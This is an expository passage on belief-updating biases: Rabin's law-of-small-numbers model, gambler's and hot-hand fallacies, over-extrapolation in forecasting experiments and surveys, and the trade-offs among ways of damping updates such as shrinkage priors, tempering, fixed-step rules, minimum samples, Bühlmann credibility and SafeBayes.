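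The pattern of over-reaction to weak signals and under-reaction to strong ones also has exceptions. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, note that signal strength usually depends on several features of a situation. In their model, someone who pays too little attention to one feature follows the pattern, but someone who neglects several may become too sensitive to another feature and over-react to weak and strong signals alike. Their experiments support the model. According to the announcement of a talk in NYU's *Weekly Seminar* (2025), the "domains" of the title are inference and forecasting.

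A made-up case shows how this could happen. Suppose the right update about a job candidate is proportional to the test score multiplied by the test's reliability. An interviewer assumes every test has a reliability of 0.6, but this one has a reliability of 0.4, which makes every reaction 50% too large. Even if the interviewer is also slightly insensitive to the score, they can still over-react to good scores as well as middling ones.

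### The law of small numbers

Besides misjudging how much a signal is worth, a learner may also have a wrong idea of what chance looks like. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "law of small numbers" for the belief that even a small sample should closely resemble the population it comes from. Rabin (2000) modeled this belief with an urn in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*.

Rabin's learner observes a fund manager whose years are independent, each with the same probability of success, but imagines that the results are drawn without replacement from an urn that is refilled after every two draws. If the urn holds four balls, an average manager, who succeeds half the time, has two good balls and two bad ones. A skilled manager, who succeeds three-quarters of the time, has three good balls and one bad one.

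| Manager | True probability of two successes | Probability according to the urn |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled (3/4) | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 6/12 |
| Average (1/2) | 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/16 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/12 |
| Ratio, skilled to average | 2.25 | 3 |

The urn makes two successes seem less likely for both managers, but drawing a good ball reduces the chance of drawing another by more when the urn held fewer to begin with. The learner therefore takes the streak as stronger evidence of skill than it is. If a third type, with a success rate of one quarter, is also possible and all three types are equally likely beforehand, the learner puts the probability that the manager is skilled at 0.75 after two successes, while the correct figure is 0.64.

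The same urn produces the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other outcome due. A learner who is certain that the manager is average thinks that one good year leaves only one good ball among three, so the chance of another good year is a third. A learner who is unsure of the manager's type makes both errors at once, and the length of the run determines which one dominates. With the three equally likely types, the correct forecast of another success is 0.58 after one success and 0.64 after two. This learner's forecast is 0.44 after one success, so the learner expects a failure, and 0.69 after two, which is too high.

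The exact timing is an artefact of refilling the urn every two draws, as Rabin acknowledges. After a third success, for example, the learner's forecast would dip to 0.61. The more general idea is that someone who expects chance to balance out quickly will look for another explanation when it doesn't, and talent is an obvious candidate.

This can make the learner see talent where there is none. Suppose every manager is average. Over two years, half of them will have two good years or two bad ones, but the learner, reasoning from the urn, expects only a third. The learner concludes that managers differ in skill, and may pay for advice from the ones who seem good. Acting on these beliefs distorts them further. An investor who keeps the early winners and drops managers after a poor start finds out that many of the winners were average, but never finds this out about the managers who were dropped.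 Rabin shows that such an investor ends up underestimating managers in general.

Noor and Payró (2026), in *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, instead model a learner who expects a coin's overall proportion of heads to move back towards its true rate. The learner's prediction therefore depends on the whole record, not just the last two tosses. After HHHTTT, the learner considers neither outcome due because the record is balanced, even though it ended in a run of tails. Noor and Payró suggest telling people that the last five of 25 tosses were heads and testing whether they would pay to see the first 20. People who care only about unbroken runs would not pay.

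In the long run, Rabin's learner can become certain of the wrong rate. The learner treats a skilled manager's years as draws without replacement from an urn of four balls, only one of them bad, so two bad years from the same urn would be impossible. When a skilled manager eventually has two such years, the learner rules out skill for good and settles on "average", even though the manager succeeds three-quarters of the time. Noor and Payró prove that their learner never rules out the true rate, because the overall proportion of successes does approach it. Their learner may still keep some belief in a wrong rate forever, if the self-correction it expects fades quickly enough as the record grows.

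### What people do after a streak

When people know the odds, as with a coin, the evidence mostly shows the gambler's fallacy, and the fallacy gets stronger as the run gets longer. In experiments by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu, people trying to imitate a fair coin repeated the last outcome 46% of the time after a single outcome, 38% after two in a row and 30% after three or more, according to Rabin's calculations. A casino study that Noor and Payró cite found that more than 65% of roulette players bet against a colour that had come up five times in a row.

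People who make up a sequence may only be trying to make it look random, and people who bet on a fair coin do equally well whichever side they choose. A 1987 experiment by Gold and Hester, described by Rabin, avoids both problems. Students heard the results of what they believed were flips of a red-and-black coin, the last four of them red. They then chose between a certain 70 points and a gamble that paid 100 points if the next flip matched their assigned colour. The certain points were chosen by 24 of the 29 students who needed red, but only 8 of the 30 who needed black. The difference was smaller when there was a 24-minute break before the flip, with 18 of 32 who needed red and 13 of 29 who needed black taking the certain points.

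When people have to infer an unknown rate, streaks can push them the other way, but there is less evidence for this. Colin Camerer's 1987 market experiment is a useful check because it varied the composition of a three-ball sample. One urn had twice as many black balls as red, and the other had the reverse. Students saw three draws and traded assets whose value depended on which urn the balls came from. Prices showed clear over-inference when the sample was two to one, the same ratio as in one of the urns, and fifty rounds of practice did not remove it. Camerer found no significant over-inference after three balls of the same colour.

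That is hard to reconcile with a simple account of streaks. Three of a kind has a likelihood ratio of 8 here, which is strong evidence, so the tendency to under-use strong signals may have cancelled the over-reaction to the streak. The two-to-one sample has a ratio of 2, close to the ratio at which Augenblick and colleagues' card players made no error on average. The over-inference from this sample is therefore more likely to come from its exact match to the proportions in one urn than from its strength as evidence.

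In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) estimated several biases together by asking people for whole belief distributions instead of single numbers. The hot-hand fallacy was the most common bias in this experiment and a major source of mistaken inference. Allowing for other biases reduced the apparent over-inference. On a simpler test, a learner who expects streaks to continue may therefore look like one who over-infers from every signal.

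### What a uniform discount would do

Halving the strength of all evidence, which amounts to tempering with a power of one half, would correct the over-reaction to the weakest signals but worsen the under-reaction to strong ones. People treated the weakest card signals as twice as strong as they were, so on the fitted curve halving would give those signals almost exactly their proper weight. But when a card should have raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, people raised it only to 0.88, and halving would reduce that to 0.73.

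In principle, the adviser could reverse the curve by lowering people's estimates of weak signals and raising their estimates of strong ones. But the right adjustment would differ between cards and basketball, and it would magnify the random errors in each person's judgment. If people have shrunk a rough estimate by about the right amount, undoing the shrinkage removes the average bias but makes individual judgments less accurate. Working out the likelihood ratio, where the data allow it, addresses the cause, which is that people don't know how strong the signal is.

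A uniform discount also works poorly for Rabin's learner. After two successes, raising the learner's ratio of 3 to the power 0.74 gives the correct 2.25. But the learner already judges one success and one failure correctly, as 1.33 times as likely from an average manager as from a skilled one. The same power would reduce that ratio to 1.24. And when the learner believes that a skilled manager cannot fail twice from the same urn, the discount does not help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

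## Evidence on extrapolating recent results

Sales, inflation and share prices change over time, unlike the mix of chips in a bookbag that people draw from, so a forecaster has to judge how much of a good result will last. Over-extrapolation means expecting more of a recent result to last than actually does.

Persistence is the share of a deviation from the average that carries over to the next period. Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves on an average day and 120 today. With a persistence of 0.6, the best forecast is 112 loaves for tomorrow (100 + 0.6 × 20), 107 for the day after and 102 for five days ahead. With a persistence of zero, each day's sales are independent and the best forecast is always 100. With a persistence of one, sales have no average to return to, and the best forecast for every future day is 120.

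In a series like this, a streak doesn't improve the forecast once the forecaster knows the average, the persistence and the latest value. If the bakery sold 120 loaves today, the forecast for tomorrow should be the same whether the two days before were good or bad.

### Forecasting a series of known persistence

In 2017, Afrouzi and colleagues recruited 207 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They randomly assigned each person to a series with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The random shocks had a standard deviation of 20, and the series with a persistence below one had an average of zero. Each participant saw 40 past values. Then, in each of 40 rounds, they forecast the next two values and then saw the first of them. More accurate forecasts earned more money. The instructions described the series only as a "stable random process."

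The table compares the true persistence with the persistence that the forecasts implied (their slope on the latest value). The last column is the true persistence divided by the implied persistence. Multiplying each forecast's distance from the mean by this ratio would have removed the over-reaction, at least on average.

| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Correcting multiplier |
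|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

People adapted their forecasts to the series they saw, but not enough. When the values were independent, they still forecast as if nearly half of the latest deviation would carry over.

People over-reacted more after streaks. In the *Internet Appendix* to the study, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues estimate how much weight forecasts put on each of the last five values. With independent draws, one value 10 points above the average raised the forecast by about 4.5 points, and five such values in a row raised it by about 6.4, though neither should have changed it. When persistence was one, the implied persistence of 0.99 was almost exactly right, but people made a smaller error by extrapolating the latest move. They put a weight of 1.16 on the latest value and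 −0.19 on the one before, so they expected a further move in the same direction, roughly a sixth as large.

Lack of data does not explain the over-reaction, since a simple regression on the forty past values recovers about the right persistence. Lack of statistical training doesn't explain it either. The experimenters repeated the task with 204 students of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, and told about half of them the type of process but not its average or persistence. When the true persistence was 0.2, the forecasts of students who knew the type implied a persistence of 0.65, compared with 0.56 for those who did not. When it was 0.6, the figures were 0.88 and 0.86. Neither difference was statistically significant. In another version of the task, higher pay for accuracy made no detectable difference.

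### Forecasts further ahead

In the published version of the study (2023), Afrouzi and colleagues add that over-reaction is stronger at longer horizons, and they tested horizons of up to ten periods. In one experiment, with all six levels of persistence pooled, each point the latest value was above the average made forecasts too high by 0.15 points one period ahead and 0.21 points two periods ahead.

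This result counts against the simplest explanation, that people just overestimate persistence. Someone who mistook independent draws for a series with a persistence of 0.45 would expect less than a thousandth of today's deviation to remain after ten periods (0.45¹⁰), so their ten-period forecast would be almost correct. But the participants' ten-period forecasts responded strongly to the latest value.

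### Competing explanations

Independent draws are a good test of theories of forecasting because the theories' predictions differ most for them. Under adaptive expectations, one of the oldest theories, each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest value and the previous forecast, with fixed weights. In the experiment, the best-fitting weight on the latest value was 0.83. That weight does not depend on the series, so the theory predicts an implied persistence of 0.83 for independent draws too, almost twice the observed figure. A related rule, which takes the latest value and adjusts it for the latest change, is further off, predicting 0.93.

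Diagnostic expectations make the opposite error. This theory builds on the work of Kahneman and Tversky, and holds that people exaggerate the probability of whatever the latest news has made more likely. As a formula,

forecast = rational forecast + θ × (change in the rational forecast due to the news)

where θ measures the strength of the bias. The best-fitting value in the experiment was 0.34. Suppose the bakery's sales have a persistence of 0.6 and were average yesterday. Today's 120 loaves should raise the forecast for tomorrow from 100 to 112, and a diagnostic forecaster would say about 116. But if each day is independent, today's sales do not change the rational forecast, so there is nothing to exaggerate. The theory then implies a persistence of zero, and people acted on 0.45.

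Afrouzi and colleagues propose instead that people misjudge the average. In their model the forecaster knows the persistence, but the latest value comes to mind first and serves as a first guess at the long-run average. Earlier values would improve the guess, but using them takes effort, so the forecaster stops early. If the true average is zero and w is the weight that the latest value keeps in the guess, then for each point in the latest value, the forecast for h periods ahead rises by

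persistence^h + (1 − persistence^h) × w

The rational response is the first term alone. For independent draws that term is zero, so an implied persistence of 0.45 means that w is 0.45. When the actual persistence is 0.6, the observed 0.85 requires a w of about 0.63. The model allows w to rise because the average matters less to the next value of a persistent series, so working it out is less worth the effort. As the horizon grows, the first term fades but the second does not, so the over-reaction remains.

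The model was built to explain the one-period forecasts, so a good fit there is weak evidence for it. The longer horizons are a better test because the experimenters did not use them to set the model's parameters. The typical gap between the model's predictions and observed implied persistence stayed below 0.05 at every horizon, while the gap for diagnostic expectations grew from 0.26 at one period to 0.55 at ten. Prompts that drew attention away from the latest value also reduced over-reaction, as the model predicts.

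A similar theory attributes over-reaction to imperfect memory. Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, describe a forecaster who sees the current value exactly but knows the past only through a noisy memory. Each period's memory is an imperfect copy of what the forecaster had in mind the period before, and a more accurate copy takes more mental resources. The forecaster therefore never learns the series' average, as someone with a perfect memory eventually would, and keeps relying on the latest value. The model implies that over-reaction is most severe when a series has little persistence, and it can roughly reproduce the amount of over-reaction in the experiment.

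The participants did not need to remember anything, since the past values were on the screen. Afrouzi and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that people can actively use only a few of the values they can see, so the limit may be on attention. The difference matters little for a remedy. In both theories, people make sensible use of too little information, and anyone who keeps a record of the long-run average could improve their forecasts by moving them towards it.

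### When people know the exact process

Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, gave 124 students at Osaka University the full equation for the process they would forecast. Its average was 75 and its persistence was 0 or 0.6. The students had to answer questions about the process correctly before they could start. In each of 40 periods, they forecast the current value, which they could not yet see, and the next one. Half of them also received a private signal equal to the current value plus random noise.

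The researchers measured the slope of people's forecasts of the next value against their forecasts of the current one, which should equal the true persistence. When persistence was zero, meaning the draws were independent, the slope was 0.64 without signals and 0.54 with them. When persistence was 0.6, the slopes were 0.76 and 0.68, though 0.68 is statistically indistinguishable from 0.6. So people over-reacted even when they could see the correct answer, most clearly when the draws were independent.

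Duffy and colleagues used these data to compare diagnostic expectations with two other explanations, overestimated persistence and overconfidence in private signals. Diagnostic expectations again fail to explain the results for independent draws. Overconfidence cannot explain over-reaction in people who received no signal. Of the 55 students who received signals and over-reacted, 44 overestimated persistence, and 23 of those 44 also trusted their signals too much. Only seven were overconfident without overestimating persistence. The researchers conclude that overestimated persistence explains the results best, though they acknowledge that it does not predict the over-reaction to signals about independent draws.

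That conclusion seems to conflict with the theory that people misjudge the average. Duffy and colleagues note that the forecasts implied a long-run average of 74 to 75, almost exactly right. But an estimate of the average that rises after good results and falls after bad ones is also right on average, and the formula above would give the same figure of 75. Long-range forecasts could distinguish the two explanations, but the students forecast only one period ahead. Still, it seems less likely that the students misjudged an average they could work out from the instructions.

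With independent draws and no signal, the correct forecast is 75 for both periods. The slope of 0.64 therefore shows only that students who forecast too high or too low for one period tended to err in the same direction for the other. It does not measure their response to the latest result and is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.45.

### Individuals and their average

In the groups with signals, individual students over-reacted, but their consensus (the median forecast) under-reacted. In the groups without signals, the consensus over-reacted as well.

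Suppose the current value is 81 and everyone expected 75. Each student sees a signal equal to 81 plus noise. The noise in this experiment was as large as the shocks to the series, so a Bayesian moves halfway from 75 to the signal, and the average Bayesian forecast is 78. If the students over-react and move two-thirds of the way, their average is 79. Each student has then moved too far given their own signal, but the average is still too low, because the signals combined would have put the value close to 81. Damping the students' reactions would improve their individual forecasts but make the consensus worse.

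### When forecasts affect the outcome

Inflation forecasts can help prompt the central bank to push inflation the other way. Linta (2026), in *Overreaction in Expectations with Endogenous Feedback*, tested whether such feedback changes how people forecast. In a laboratory in Toulouse, 143 students forecast a series with a persistence of 0 or 0.9 for 45 periods. About half worked in groups of six whose average forecast pushed the series in the opposite direction by half the size of that forecast. These students knew the direction of the feedback but did not see the equation.

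With a persistence of zero, each extra point in the latest known value made forecasts too high by 0.65 points without feedback and by 0.49 points with it. With a persistence of 0.9, the figures were 0.24 and 0.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under Linta's model, people who ignored the feedback would have overshot more with it than without it, so the students probably allowed for it, though they still over-reacted in all four groups.

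### Professional forecasters, investors and managers

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) studies 22 series of professional forecasts, some going back to 1968, from two American surveys. Each survey has about 40 forecasters at a time, who predict variables such as growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates about a year ahead.

The test comparing forecast errors with revisions showed that individual forecasters over-reacted in most series. When the researchers fitted diagnostic expectations to the data, θ averaged about 0.5, meaning forecasters reacted to news about 50% too strongly. If the news justified raising a growth forecast from 2% to 3%, a typical forecaster would have raised it to 3.5%. Over-reaction was weaker for more persistent series, as in the laboratory. The consensus forecast usually under-reacted, as it did among the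 students with private signals.

These forecasters may have had motives other than accuracy. Bordalo and colleagues note that in a contest where only the best forecast wins, forecasters have an incentive to put too much weight on private information. Some of the measured over-reaction could therefore be deliberate, and training people to update less would not remove it.

Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer (2014) compared six sets of survey data from 1963 to 2011 and found that investors expected higher returns after the stock market had risen, but the returns that followed tended to be lower. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues built an index of expected long-term earnings growth for S&P 500 companies. When the index was high, earnings later tended to disappoint and share returns were low.

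Share prices also provide indirect evidence. Shares that are cheap relative to a company's book value tend to earn higher returns, perhaps because investors over-reacted to earlier bad news. Afrouzi and colleagues tested whether this effect was larger for companies whose sales growth was less persistent. In American data from 1980 to 2019, a one-point rise in the ratio of book value to market value was associated with a return the next year about 19 percentage points higher for companies at the lower quartile of persistence, and about 12 points higher for those at the upper quartile. The direction of this difference fits the experiment, but it is weak evidence of over-reaction, since cheap shares may also earn more because they are riskier.

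Using a survey of American firms, Jose Maria Barrero found that managers' sales forecasts were too high after good results and too low after bad ones. In his model, managers who over-extrapolate and are too sure of their forecasts hire and fire too readily, which costs the typical firm a few per cent of its value. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how managers turn forecasts into decisions, and nobody has observed the loss directly.

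### Where forecasters under-react

Financial analysts are the main exception. Bordalo and colleagues cite Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and others (2019), who found that individual analysts under-react when they forecast companies' earnings a year ahead. But analysts over-react when they forecast long-term earnings growth. Similarly, forecasters over-react when they predict long-term interest rates, while individual forecasters under-react when they predict short-term ones.

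Afrouzi and colleagues found under-reaction in analysts' next-quarter sales forecasts for most companies, but the forecasts shifted towards over-reaction when a company's sales growth was less persistent. The researchers suggest that heavy reliance on the latest value causes over-reaction, while noisy news and infrequent updating cause under-reaction. The causes of under-reaction were weak in the experiment, where values were clear and participants made a new forecast every round. An analyst who follows dozens of companies, by contrast, may well be slow to take in what the latest report means.

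The direction of the error can also change over time. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that after an economy-wide shock, expectations move too little at first and overshoot later. A rule that shrank every revision would therefore make the early errors larger, even if it helped later.

### Why one discount cannot suit every series

Suppose an adviser halves every forecast's distance from the average. In the laboratory experiment, this would have been almost exactly right when the true persistence was 0.4, because it would have cut the persistence implied by people's forecasts from 0.77 to 0.39. With independent draws, where the true persistence is zero, it would have halved the error but left an implied persistence of 0.23. When the true persistence was 0.8, people over-reacted slightly, expecting 0.91 of a deviation to carry over. Halving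 would have reduced that to 0.46, an under-reaction three times as large as the original error.

Damping is therefore most useful for individual forecasts of series that return quickly to their average, especially forecasts several periods ahead. The bakery's manager would need strong damping if sales were nearly independent from day to day, and hardly any if a good day usually meant that the bakery had gained regular customers. An analyst who under-reacts to earnings needs to make larger revisions. If the analyst makes only 80% of the revision that the news warrants, halving it would leave 40%.

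## Ways to damp the update, and how to set the amount

Halving every reaction would correct some of the errors described so far and worsen others, so damping a learner's updates requires choosing a method as well as an amount. The running example shows how the common methods differ. After three successes in three trials, the learner with a uniform prior estimates a success rate of 0.8. The benchmark estimate from the Beta(5,5) prior is 0.615, and the known option succeeds 65% of the time.

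### A stronger prior

A learner can pull its estimate towards the average of comparable options, which statisticians call shrinkage:

estimate = w × observed share of successes + (1 − w) × average of comparable options, where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of trials and k is the strength of the prior, measured in trials. With the uniform prior (k = 2), three successes get a weight of 3/5 and the estimate is 0.8. With k = 10, the weight falls to 3/13 and the estimate to 0.615.

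A stronger prior corrects base-rate neglect. Using one assumes that the learner knows of comparable options and that an option's success rate stays the same over time. The prior's effect fades automatically as trials accumulate. With k = 10, the data have half the weight after 10 trials and 91% after 100.

### Linear damping

Linear damping takes a weighted average of the old belief and the Bayesian update:

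new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

With γ = 0.5, the uniform-prior learner moves from 0.5 to 0.65 if it applies the formula once to all three successes, but to 0.70 if it applies the formula after every trial, because each update then starts from a belief that has already moved. An adviser who recommends moving "halfway" therefore also has to say how often to apply the formula.

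The formula is exactly right when the delivery records might belong to some other supplier, picked at random. If the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the three records were misfiled in this way, the correct belief is halfway between the old one and the Bayesian update, because misfiled records would contain no information about this supplier. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* gives the general version, in which a damped belief equals the Bayesian belief of someone who mixes each hypothesis's predictions with the average prediction of all the hypotheses.

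Linear damping works less well as a repair for the wrong prior. To turn the uniform-prior estimate into the benchmark, γ would have to be (n + 2)/(n + 10), which is 0.27 after one trial, 0.38 after three and 0.60 after ten. A fixed γ is therefore right for only one length of record. If the learner applies γ = 0.5 once to the whole record, it will estimate about 0.65 for an option with 800 successes in 1,000 trials. Applying γ after each trial avoids this error, because the old belief then reflects the earlier evidence.

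The weight should also be the same for good and bad news. In an example from Kovach, an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.625. Good news, which also has a probability of 0.625, should raise this to 0.8, and bad news should lower it to 0.33. If the agent moves halfway in both cases, its average next belief is still 0.625. But if it moves 80% of the way after good news and 20% after bad, the average is 0.69, and it can expect to become more optimistic whether or not the hypothesis is true.

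### Tempering

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η below one before applying Bayes' rule:

new belief ∝ old belief × (likelihood)^η

Each trial then counts as a fraction η of a trial. With a uniform prior, the estimate after s successes in n trials is (1 + ηs)/(2 + ηn). For η = 0.5 and three successes in three trials, the estimate is 2.5/3.5, or 0.714.

Tempering corrects over-counting. If a learner has the right prior but counts every trial five times, setting η = 0.2 restores the benchmark completely. Tempering also suits results that are not independent. If three deliveries went out in the same quiet week and amount to one piece of evidence, η should be one third, which lowers the estimate from the Beta(5,5) prior from 0.615 to 0.545.

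In this example, an exponent of 0.2 would also correct the estimates of the learner with the uniform prior, because (1 + 0.2s)/(2 + 0.2n) equals (5 + s)/(10 + n). In general, tempering by η has the same effect on the estimate as replacing k with k/η, so the effects of the two corrections fade at the same rate.

After three successes, the benchmark belief and the tempered uniform belief have the same average but differ in certainty. The benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.13 and gives a 42% chance that the new option beats the known one, while the tempered belief has a standard deviation of 0.26 and gives a 50% chance. Unlike the prior's effect on certainty, the exponent's effect doesn't fade as data accumulate, so after 1,000 trials a learner with η = 0.2 is still about as unsure as if it had seen 200.

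The difference is easiest to see with two hypotheses. Suppose a good supplier is punctual 80% of the time and an ordinary one 50%, so each punctual delivery multiplies the odds that the supplier is good by 1.6. The table shows how many punctual deliveries in a row a buyer needs to reach a given level of confidence.

| Odds that the supplier is good | Even prior odds, no tempering | Prior odds of 1 to 5, no tempering | Even prior odds, η = 0.5 |
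|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 15 | 19 | 30 |

The sceptical prior costs four extra deliveries at either level. Tempering doubles the number needed, however high the buyer sets the bar.

### A smaller step

Many learners, human and mechanical, keep only a running estimate and move it part of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest outcome − old estimate)

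An outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Three successes raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.83 if the step α is 0.3, and to 0.64 if it is 0.1.

Insurers have long used such a rule. *Experience Rating and Credibility* (Bühlmann, 1967) describes how American companies set a new premium rate as a weighted average of the old rate and the latest losses. The weight on the latest losses depends on the volume of business and is one above a set volume. Bühlmann says the formula had been found to do "an excellent job", although actuaries were still looking for its justification.

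The Bayesian benchmark is also a step rule, but its steps shrink. With k = 10 they are 1/11, 1/12, 1/13 and so on. A fixed step of 0.1 is close to these at first but later becomes too large. Suppose an option has succeeded 50 times in 100 trials, both estimates stand at 0.5, and three successes follow. The benchmark rises to 0.513, while the fixed-step learner rises to 0.64, as it would have with no earlier record. Damping that looks adequate on a new option can therefore leave strong over-reaction to every later streak.

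For the same reason, an estimate updated with a fixed step α never settles. In the long run it varies around the true rate p with a variance of α/(2 − α) × p(1 − p). For an option that succeeds half the time, the standard deviation is 0.11 with a step of 0.1 and 0.21 with a step of 0.3. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* shows that when the model is wrong, beliefs under linear damping after every trial also keep moving if γ is constant, while predictions settle if γ shrinks in proportion to 1/n or 1/√n.

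A fixed step makes sense if the success rate changes, because old results then become less relevant. In *Topics in Credibility Theory*, a study note for actuaries, Dean (2005) calls constancy over time a major assumption that is easily violated in practice. For example, young drivers get better, and firms introduce procedures that reduce their losses. A smaller step helps a learner that puts too much weight on the latest result, but the right size depends on how fast the rate changes.

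### A minimum sample

The simplest rule is to leave the estimate unchanged until there have been enough trials. With a minimum of five trials, an estimate that starts at 0.5 is still 0.5 after three successes in three.

Insurers were asking how large such a sample should be by 1914, when Mowbray published a paper on how large a payroll an insurer needed to observe to get "a dependable pure premium", according to the textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*. A common standard is that the observed average should fall within 5% of the true one with 90% probability. For an option that succeeds half the time, this takes about 1,080 trials, far more than most buyers will ever have.

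A shorter minimum delays the over-reaction but doesn't prevent it. On the fifth trial the uniform-prior learner's estimate jumps to the value its usual formula gives. The learner then switches if it has seen four successes in five, even though the benchmark estimate is only 0.60. It needs 1.2 fewer successes to switch than the benchmark does, regardless of the number of trials. This gap matters less in longer records because fewer of them have a success count that falls inside it. If the learner decides after one trial, it switches wrongly for 50% of new options. The figure falls to 17% after five trials and 6% after twenty.

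A minimum-sample rule needs no prior and is easy to enforce, so it suits learners whose reasoning nobody can inspect. But it treats strong and weak early evidence alike, and running the required trials takes resources.

| Method | Setting | Estimate after 3 in 3 | Fault it repairs best | Effect as data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger prior | k = 10 | 0.615 | Base-rate neglect | Fades |
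| Linear damping, applied once | γ = 0.5 | 0.65 | Too much trust in a record that may be spurious | Does not fade |
| Tempering | η = 0.5 | 0.714 | Over-counting the evidence | Fades from the estimate but not from the certainty |
| Smaller step | α = 0.1 | 0.64 | Too much weight on the latest result | Estimate never settles |
| Minimum sample | 5 trials | 0.5 | Acting too early | Stops at the fifth trial |

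All but the stronger prior start from the uniform-prior learner's belief or from an estimate of 0.5.

### Setting the strength of the prior

Bühlmann showed how to calculate k from two quantities. One is the noise, which is how much single results vary around an option's own average. The other is the variance between options, which is how much those averages differ from each other. If the learner gives the record a weight of w, its expected squared error is

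w² × noise/n + (1 − w)² × variance between options

The first term is the cost of trusting luck, and the second is the cost of ignoring real differences. The sum is smallest when w = n/(n + k), with

k = noise / variance between options

For Beta(5,5), the variance between options is 1/44. The noise is the average of p(1 − p) over all options, which is 1/4 − 1/44, or 10/44. Dividing the noise by the variance gives 10, the benchmark's k. For successes and failures in general, k = m(1 − m)/V − 1, where m is the average success rate and V is the variance between options. The uniform prior has k = 2 because it implies a standard deviation of 0.29 between options, about twice the true figure of 0.15, which is why the learner over-reacts.

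Dean reaches the same formula by weighting two estimates, the option's own record and the group average, in inverse proportion to their variances. He applies it to counts as well as successes. In one example, policyholders' expected numbers of claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1 a year, and each one's claims follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events). The noise is then 1/2, the variance between policyholders is 1/12 and k is 6, so three years of claims should get a weight of one third.

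Bühlmann's derivation assumes nothing about the shape of either distribution, so it is widely usable, but it finds only the best rule that is linear in the observed share. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains that this rule matches Bayes' rule exactly when the prior is a beta distribution. With other priors, the two can differ noticeably. Suppose one supplier in six is punctual 80% of the time and the rest 50%, which gives k = 18.8. After ten deliveries, all punctual, the formula gives 0.71 but Bayes' rule gives 0.79, because the buyer can be almost certain that the supplier is one of the 80% group.

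Bühlmann also reports an argument from a letter by Paul Thyrion. Policyholders with the same record should, as a group, pay for their own claims, and the average of the Bayesian belief is the estimate that achieves this. A buyer could check k in the same way, by taking all past suppliers that began with three successes and comparing their later performance with the estimate of 0.615.

### Setting the exponent

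There is no similar formula for the exponent, because it depends on what is wrong with the model or the learner. The usual approach is to try several values and see which one would have predicted later data best. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, do this with an algorithm called SafeBayes:

1. List some candidate exponents, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.
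2. For each one, go through the data in order and calculate the tempered belief from the earlier outcomes only.
3. Score that belief on the next outcome and add up the scores.
4. Choose the exponent with the lowest total loss, or the largest such exponent if there is a tie.

SafeBayes scores a prediction by taking minus the logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis gives to the outcome, then averaging the results. The usual rule averages the probabilities first and then takes minus the logarithm. Suppose two equally plausible hypotheses give an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The ordinary loss is 0.69, the same as if both had given it 0.5, but the SafeBayes loss is 1.20. The SafeBayes rule therefore penalises beliefs spread over hypotheses that disagree. Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing the exponent by the ordinary score tended to give a value near one and did not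 improve predictions when the model was wrong, since a mixture of bad hypotheses can score well even if none of them is close to the truth.

In their main example, the true curve is a flat line, and half of the data points have noise around it while the other half have none. The model wrongly assumes equal noise everywhere. With 100 points and curves of up to degree 50, ordinary Bayesian inference fitted a wavy line. SafeBayes set the exponent to about 0.4 and performed very well. Across their experiments, SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was wrong in this way, and hardly worse when the model was right. They caution that it is unclear how often real data cause this problem.

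A learner should not use SafeBayes on the streak that it is trying to judge. For a learner with a uniform prior that sees three successes in three trials, the total loss is 1.83 with an exponent of 1, 2.17 with 0.5 and 2.55 with 0.2. The largest exponent has the lowest loss because, during an unbroken streak, raising the estimate more after each success gives a better prediction of the next one. The learner has to set the exponent from the records of other options, including those whose early streaks ended.

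Even with plenty of such records, SafeBayes would not fix this learner, because the learner's fault is a weak prior and SafeBayes addresses a different fault. Suppose the learner sees three trials of each of many options and predicts the fourth. The ordinary score is best, on average, at an exponent of 0.2, which gives the benchmark estimates. The SafeBayes score is worse at 0.2 than at 1 (an average loss of 0.91 against 0.86) because a low exponent leaves the belief widely spread.

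### Whether a tuned exponent predicts better

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that as the sample grows, predictions made with any exponent in a fixed range become practically the same, whether or not the model is right. In the running example, exponents of 1 and 0.2 give predictions of 0.794 and 0.773 after 80 successes in 100 trials, and 0.799 and 0.797 after 800 in 1,000. But they also show that the exponent can matter in small samples. In their experiment with successes and failures, it still affected predictions at 100 trials, so it can matter after a streak of three.

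The exponent is also hardest to choose when the sample is small. McLatchie and colleagues tried choosing it by cross-validation, which leaves out each observation in turn and predicts it from the rest. In small samples, they usually got either zero, which gives no weight to the data, or infinity, which gives no weight to the prior.

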